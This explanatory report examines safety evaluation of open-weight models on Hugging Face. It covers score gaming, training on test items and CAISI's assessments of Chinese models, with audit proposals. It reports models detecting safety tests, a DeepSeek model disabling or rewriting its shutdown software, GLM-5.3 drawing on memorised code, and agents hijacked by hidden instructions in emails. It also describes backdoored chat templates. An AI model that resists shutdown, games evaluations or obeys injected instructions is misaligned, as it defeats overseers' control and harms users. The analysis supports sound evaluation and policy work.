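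Nobody could enforce a limit on how many versions of a model a publisher tests before uploading one to a hub, because publishers can run public safety tests themselves. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes ten versions of a model, each with a true refusal rate of 90% on harmful requests, and tests each on a different random set of 200. The highest of the ten scores will be about 93% on average. If the publisher uploads that version, the hub should retest it on new requests before showing a score, which would then be about 90% on average.

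### Scores on the model's own page

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which puts test scores on a model's page and collects them into a leaderboard for each test. The scores are in text files stored with the model, so anyone can see when they changed. Any user can submit a score for any model, with a link to the evidence. But Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) states that a model's publisher can close other people's submissions and hide results. A publisher could presumably hide a bad safety score posted by an outsider.

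Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that the "verified" badge on some scores means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, a standard testing program. The publisher can't simply have typed in a number. The badge doesn't show that the publisher kept the test questions out of the model's training data, or that the score came from the first attempt. The hub's developer documentation calls verified results ["independently verified"](Hugging Face), which could suggest that an outsider chose and ran the test.

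The documented format has a field for the version of the test but none for that of the model. Downloaders could compare the dates in the page's history to see whether the publisher has replaced the weights since the test, but few are likely to.

None of Hugging Face's official benchmarks seems to measure safety. *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, from Hugging Face's evaluation team, OpenEvals, covers 11 official benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language. Hugging Face has to approve each new benchmark. People request additions in a Hugging Face thread called *New Benchmark Dataset*, and their proposals include tests of Estonian, Taiwanese law and reading formulas in PDFs. A staff member replied to one request that the hub was limiting the number of benchmarks for now.

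Later additions make scores easier to trace. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that links a score to a full record of who ran the test and with what settings. The tool works with four official benchmarks, none about safety. In June, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced a search filter for models that run on a particular chip. A similar filter could cover refusal scores.

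### Training on the test

A publisher can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, or on similar ones. Singh and colleagues measured how much this can help by fine-tuning models on different amounts of Arena data. A model fine-tuned without any Arena data beat Llama-3.1-8B on 23.5% of the questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, the model won on 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so it had mostly become better at Arena's kind of question. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

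Training on test questions could also quickly ruin a safety score. Suppose 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones pass a test, so its discriminating power is 0.90. If half the publishers of unsafe models train their models on the questions and pass, the share of unsafe models that pass, l, rises to about 0.53 and discriminating power falls to about 0.43.

But training on a safety test can also make a model safer. A model that learns to refuse 500 published requests may also refuse others like them, much as in Alssum and colleagues' remedy for weakened refusals. A hub could check for this by also testing the model on a secret set of requests. If the model refuses 98% of the public requests and 95% of the secret ones, it has probably become safer, but if it refuses only 60% of the secret ones, it has mostly memorised the test.

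Community Evals aims to let anyone repeat a test, but if the questions are available to anyone, publishers can train their models on them. Hugging Face accepts that the system won't stop publishers from doing so.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" showed that a cue as simple as the year can switch a language model's behaviour. A publisher could use the style of a well-known safety test as the cue. A capable model could also learn during training to behave differently on tests, without anyone intending it.

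It's unclear how many hosted models do this. One check is to rewrite the test's requests as ordinary messages, with typing errors and irrelevant background, and see whether the model still refuses them. A large drop in refusals could mean that the model recognises the test, or just that they are fragile. Either would be a good reason to choose another model.

### Safety scores and general ability

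A model can score well on capability but poorly on safety, so a safety leaderboard gives people information that a capability leaderboard doesn't. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed 61.7% of ordinary tasks, which was competitive with proprietary models. But direct attacks on it succeeded 70.0% of the time, and it was much less safe than any of the proprietary models.

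*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. A ranking of all 72 would mostly separate proprietary models from open ones, which doesn't help someone choosing between models on a hub. Age may matter too, since the worst proprietary model was an old version of GPT-3.5, with violations in 93.3% of cases.

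*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that five open-weight models ranked fairly similarly on safety from one subject to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. The largest model was the safest and the smallest was the least safe, but the models also differed in their training, so size may not be the reason.

An overall score would have hidden big differences between subjects. Llama 3.3 complied with none of 60 requests about environmental crime, while Mistral Nemo complied with all 60 about surveillance. A hub should show scores by subject. It could also compare each model with others of similar ability, so that downloaders who have already chosen a level of performance can see which models are safer than usual at that level.

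### Backdoors on a leaderboard

Safety scores are almost useless for detecting a well-hidden backdoor, so a model like those in "Sleeper Agents" could top a safety leaderboard.

Arena had collected about 3 million votes by the time Singh and colleagues studied it. Even the prompts behind all those votes would almost certainly not have included a trigger that was one exact sequence of four words. A looser trigger, such as a topic, would come up much more often, but a voter comparing two programs might not notice that one had a security hole.

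An attacker could also exploit another model's score by uploading a compressed copy of the top-ranked model with hidden instructions in its chat template. People who had seen the ranking might trust the copy. As with certificates, tying each score to the hash of the tested file would make this harder.

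## Third-party evaluations and audits of open models

An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by downloading the same file as everyone else and testing it on questions the publisher has never seen. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

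### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on CAISI's own cloud servers, using weights downloaded from Hugging Face. Staff chose a compressed version because it seemed to be the one Z.ai served to its customers, and they checked their set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

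CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack the model while it worked as an agent. For example, an agent that sorts someone's email may open a message telling it to send their passwords to a stranger. If it obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI built a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever worked best on each model in a trial run. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

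CAISI then had a program invent new attacks and adapt them to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI thinks the model helps with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

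CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add, but tested the open models with no filters, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Testing without filters matches what people get when they download a model, but a company that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 might do better than these results suggest.

### What Z.ai left out

Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding tests, with performance roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had published no results for cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards.

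In Golding's terms, Z.ai probably didn't report on hijacking because it had no result, since a company that knew its model resisted every public attack would have had a good reason to say so. A downloader who assumed the worst would have been wrong about hijacking, although the biology results were unimpressive.

Z.ai published more about its next model, GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August, four weeks after NIST (2026) released CAISI's findings. The model's Hugging Face card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes a run of ExploitBench, the Chrome test that CAISI had used. CAISI's report may have encouraged this, but Z.ai also had a strong cyber score to promote. ExploitBench provides useful information about how well a model can attack software, but it doesn't measure what the model will refuse to do.

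Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company worked with vetted security partners. The security firm Irregular later tested the released version on 13 simulated attacks. The model still refused none of them and completed three at least once, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

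### Mostly tests of ability

CAISI's other reports on open models vary a lot in what they cover:

| Models | Published | Results on hijacking | Results on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | Only as seen during cyber tests |

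NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports much worse results for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek than GLM-5.2 later had. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents running on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

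CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only on ability and cost. V4 Pro looked about level with two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it was closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result. The difference between the two sets of results doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public test questions, because V4 Pro was also well behind on a public set of hacking challenges.

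Ten days later, researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI covered some of what CAISI had left out. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that attackers with little skill could get past its safeguards almost every time. A ten-minute check of its refusals would have missed this weakness, which is good evidence for the prediction that the usual checks miss some flaws.

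CAISI measured the ability, downloads and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English-speaking downloader could easily miss the higher rate in Chinese.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and published their results on 23 July, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

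All five reports cover cyber ability, but only two cover hijacking, and none of the published findings mentions a search for backdoors. Governments want to know how well a foreign model can hack. A company choosing an email assistant would learn more from the hijacking test, because hijacking would hurt the company and wouldn't show up in a quick trial.

### Can CAISI be neutral?

CAISI has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. Its duties include assessing the state of international competition and, under President Trump's AI Action Plan, evaluating leading Chinese models. When it published the first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI also works with American developers.

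This probably affects which models CAISI tests more than the scores they get. Every open model that CAISI has made the subject of a report is Chinese, while American open models appear only for comparison. The two other open models named in the set-up for the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, are also Chinese. Someone choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American open model learns little from those tests about which is safer.

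However, CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It reported that GLM-5.2 did well on hijacking tests, and found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and CAISI had also chosen Opus 4.6 as GLM-5.2's closest match. The two institutes work together, so the UK result isn't a fully independent check, but they used different tests.

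Chinese groups have also published criticism of Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without money or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it had just received a shutdown warning. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

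CAISI meets several of the conditions for credible certification. Taxpayers fund it, the publisher doesn't choose it, and it can test the public file without warning anyone. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't repeat its private tests, though keeping them private also stops developers from training on them. CAISI could partly address this by running the hijacking test on several American open models, including NVIDIA's, and publishing those results too.

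### Testing the service instead of the download

Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's online service, as FAR.AI did with V4 Pro. An online service can include filters that aren't in the downloaded file. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by another Chinese group, Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, and the 40% figure is the relevant one for someone who downloads the model.

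Testing the file itself avoids that mistake but leaves others. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated, and Fangcun noticed the same in V4.1 Flash. Models may also have memorized the answers, a problem that disconnecting them from the internet doesn't prevent. Irregular planted security flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a memorized version of the original code.

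### AI Assurance Levels

A test of one model doesn't show whether its developer hid bad results or ignored warnings from staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, partly because of the risk of adverse selection among AI developers.

One proposal defines an audit as a rigorous outside check based on access to non-public information, and sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how certain the auditor is of its findings, so a company could get a high-assurance finding that its safety is poor.

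| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online connection, and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training records, safety documents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
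| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus computer hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's claims about anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, which can expose a developer that published only its best scores, but a developer determined to cheat could still fool them. AAL-4 is meant to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain business if audits became standard.

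### How far public weights can take an auditor

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for closed models and state that only part of their proposal applies to open ones. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 doesn't meet their definition of an audit, even at AAL-1, because CAISI used nothing private from Z.ai. Although the public has almost no access to Z.ai itself, anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can examine all its weights, which auditors of a closed model would normally get only at AAL-3.

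| Question | Are the weights enough? | What else an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers hijack the model? | Yes, for known kinds of attack | Nothing |
| What could it do without its refusals? | Yes, by removing them and testing again | Nothing |
| Did someone plant a backdoor? | Sometimes | Training data and records |
| Did the developer publish only its best results? | No | Internal test records (AAL-2) |
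| Did staff know about a flaw before release? | No | Interviews and decision records (AAL-2) |

The last two questions matter most for the lemons theory, because they concern what publishers know and don't disclose. Outside testing can't answer them, but a developer of an open model can let auditors see its records. OpenAI has partly done this. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside experts to criticise its risk assessment and showed them unpublished drafts on how dangerous the models might become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. Z.ai or DeepSeek could do the same and go further, up to a full AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit.

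The higher audit levels make little sense for most derivative models. If one person compresses a model on a home computer, there are no staff to interview or safety meetings to review. An auditor would learn more by testing the compressed model and comparing it with the original.

Public weights also make one part of auditing easier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can change its online service after an audit, so auditors have to keep checking that customers are using the model they tested. For a downloaded file, comparing hashes shows whether it is the same one the auditors tested.

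### When the safeguards come off

The UK institute points out that once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. That isn't much for an attacker whom refusals would otherwise stop.

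CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse because it didn't test versions of the models with their refusals removed. The public therefore can't learn much from a good refusal score about what criminals can do with a model. The score is more useful to honest downloaders, such as a school looking for a homework helper, as long as they use the original model.

Resistance to hijacking should survive better, since hardly anyone would remove it on purpose. But fine-tuning may weaken it by accident, as it can weaken refusals. CAISI's report covers only Z.ai's own release, so a company that used a fine-tuned GLM-5.2 would have to repeat the test.

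DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December 2026, accounts for the loss of safeguards when a model's weights are released. According to ChinaTechNews, the company will require separate approval to release the weights, even for a model already approved for its online service. It will turn off its external filters and test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best existing open model in all four areas can follow the normal release process. Stronger models need approval from an ethics committee. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of the four, DeepSeek will release it only if an analysis shows a safety margin.

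The policy came out about a week after Concordia's test. Future model cards will have to state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish. But DeepSeek will run the tests itself and rely on expert judgement rather than fixed limits, and it hasn't promised to publish the full analysis for its strongest models. The policy's four dangers don't include hijacking or backdoors, so it would do more to protect the public from misuse than to protect downloaders from lemons.

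### Eight models out of three million

CAISI has published findings on about eight open models since September 2025, including GLM-5.3, while the hub has more than 3 million models. The House committees describe how companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. So even a company that reads every CAISI report may not know that one applies to its software.

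Full audits cost too much to ever cover derivatives. At the lowest AAL-1 estimate of $300,000 per audit, auditing the roughly 180 new Qwen derivatives that appear on a slow day would cost $54 million. But auditing the 200 most popular models, which get about half of all downloads, would cost $60 million to $120 million. That is less than 1% of what NVIDIA has agreed to pay for Hugging Face, and many of those 200 models are probably too simple to need an audit.

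Once a test exists, running it on another model can be cheap. The UK institute estimates that one attempt at its 32-step network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the money goes to the people who design tests and interpret the results. A sensible approach would be to examine the parent model in depth, then run a short automatic set of hijacking and refusal tests on each popular derivative. Experts would need to review a derivative only if it did much worse than its parent.

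How soon an evaluation is published also matters. NIST published CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) summarises a proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. Three days is enough for automated tests, but not for a careful search for new attacks.

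### Who could pay for more tests

Governments already pay for some safety testing. When a public body publishes a test, every downloader benefits without waiting for another to pay. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety tests of leading AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart, CAISI, had much less.

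Public buyers could also encourage third-party testing. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies. CAISI will help evaluate models for USAi, a service that gives agencies access to AI models. If agencies accepted only tested models and published the results, other downloaders could use those results for free. Publishers who wanted government users would also have a reason to take more care. This would mostly help well-known models, because an agency is unlikely to consider a student's derivative model.

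The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to have independent evaluations, at least if they can find qualified testers. As of January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, so the code did not cover many of the companies that publish popular open models.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, though insurers that exclude AI claims are unlikely to pay. They don't recommend any one system, since there is little evidence beyond a few studies like the one in Gujarat.

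They also mention levies on industry or on business users. For example, charging $300 a year to each of the 200,000 companies that find or deploy AI through Hugging Face would raise $60 million a year. The levy would be difficult to collect, because a company could avoid it by downloading the same models from another site. Hugging Face could instead pay for tests out of its own income, or NVIDIA could pay, which it could certainly afford to do. In either case, an outside body would need to choose the testers and the models they examined.
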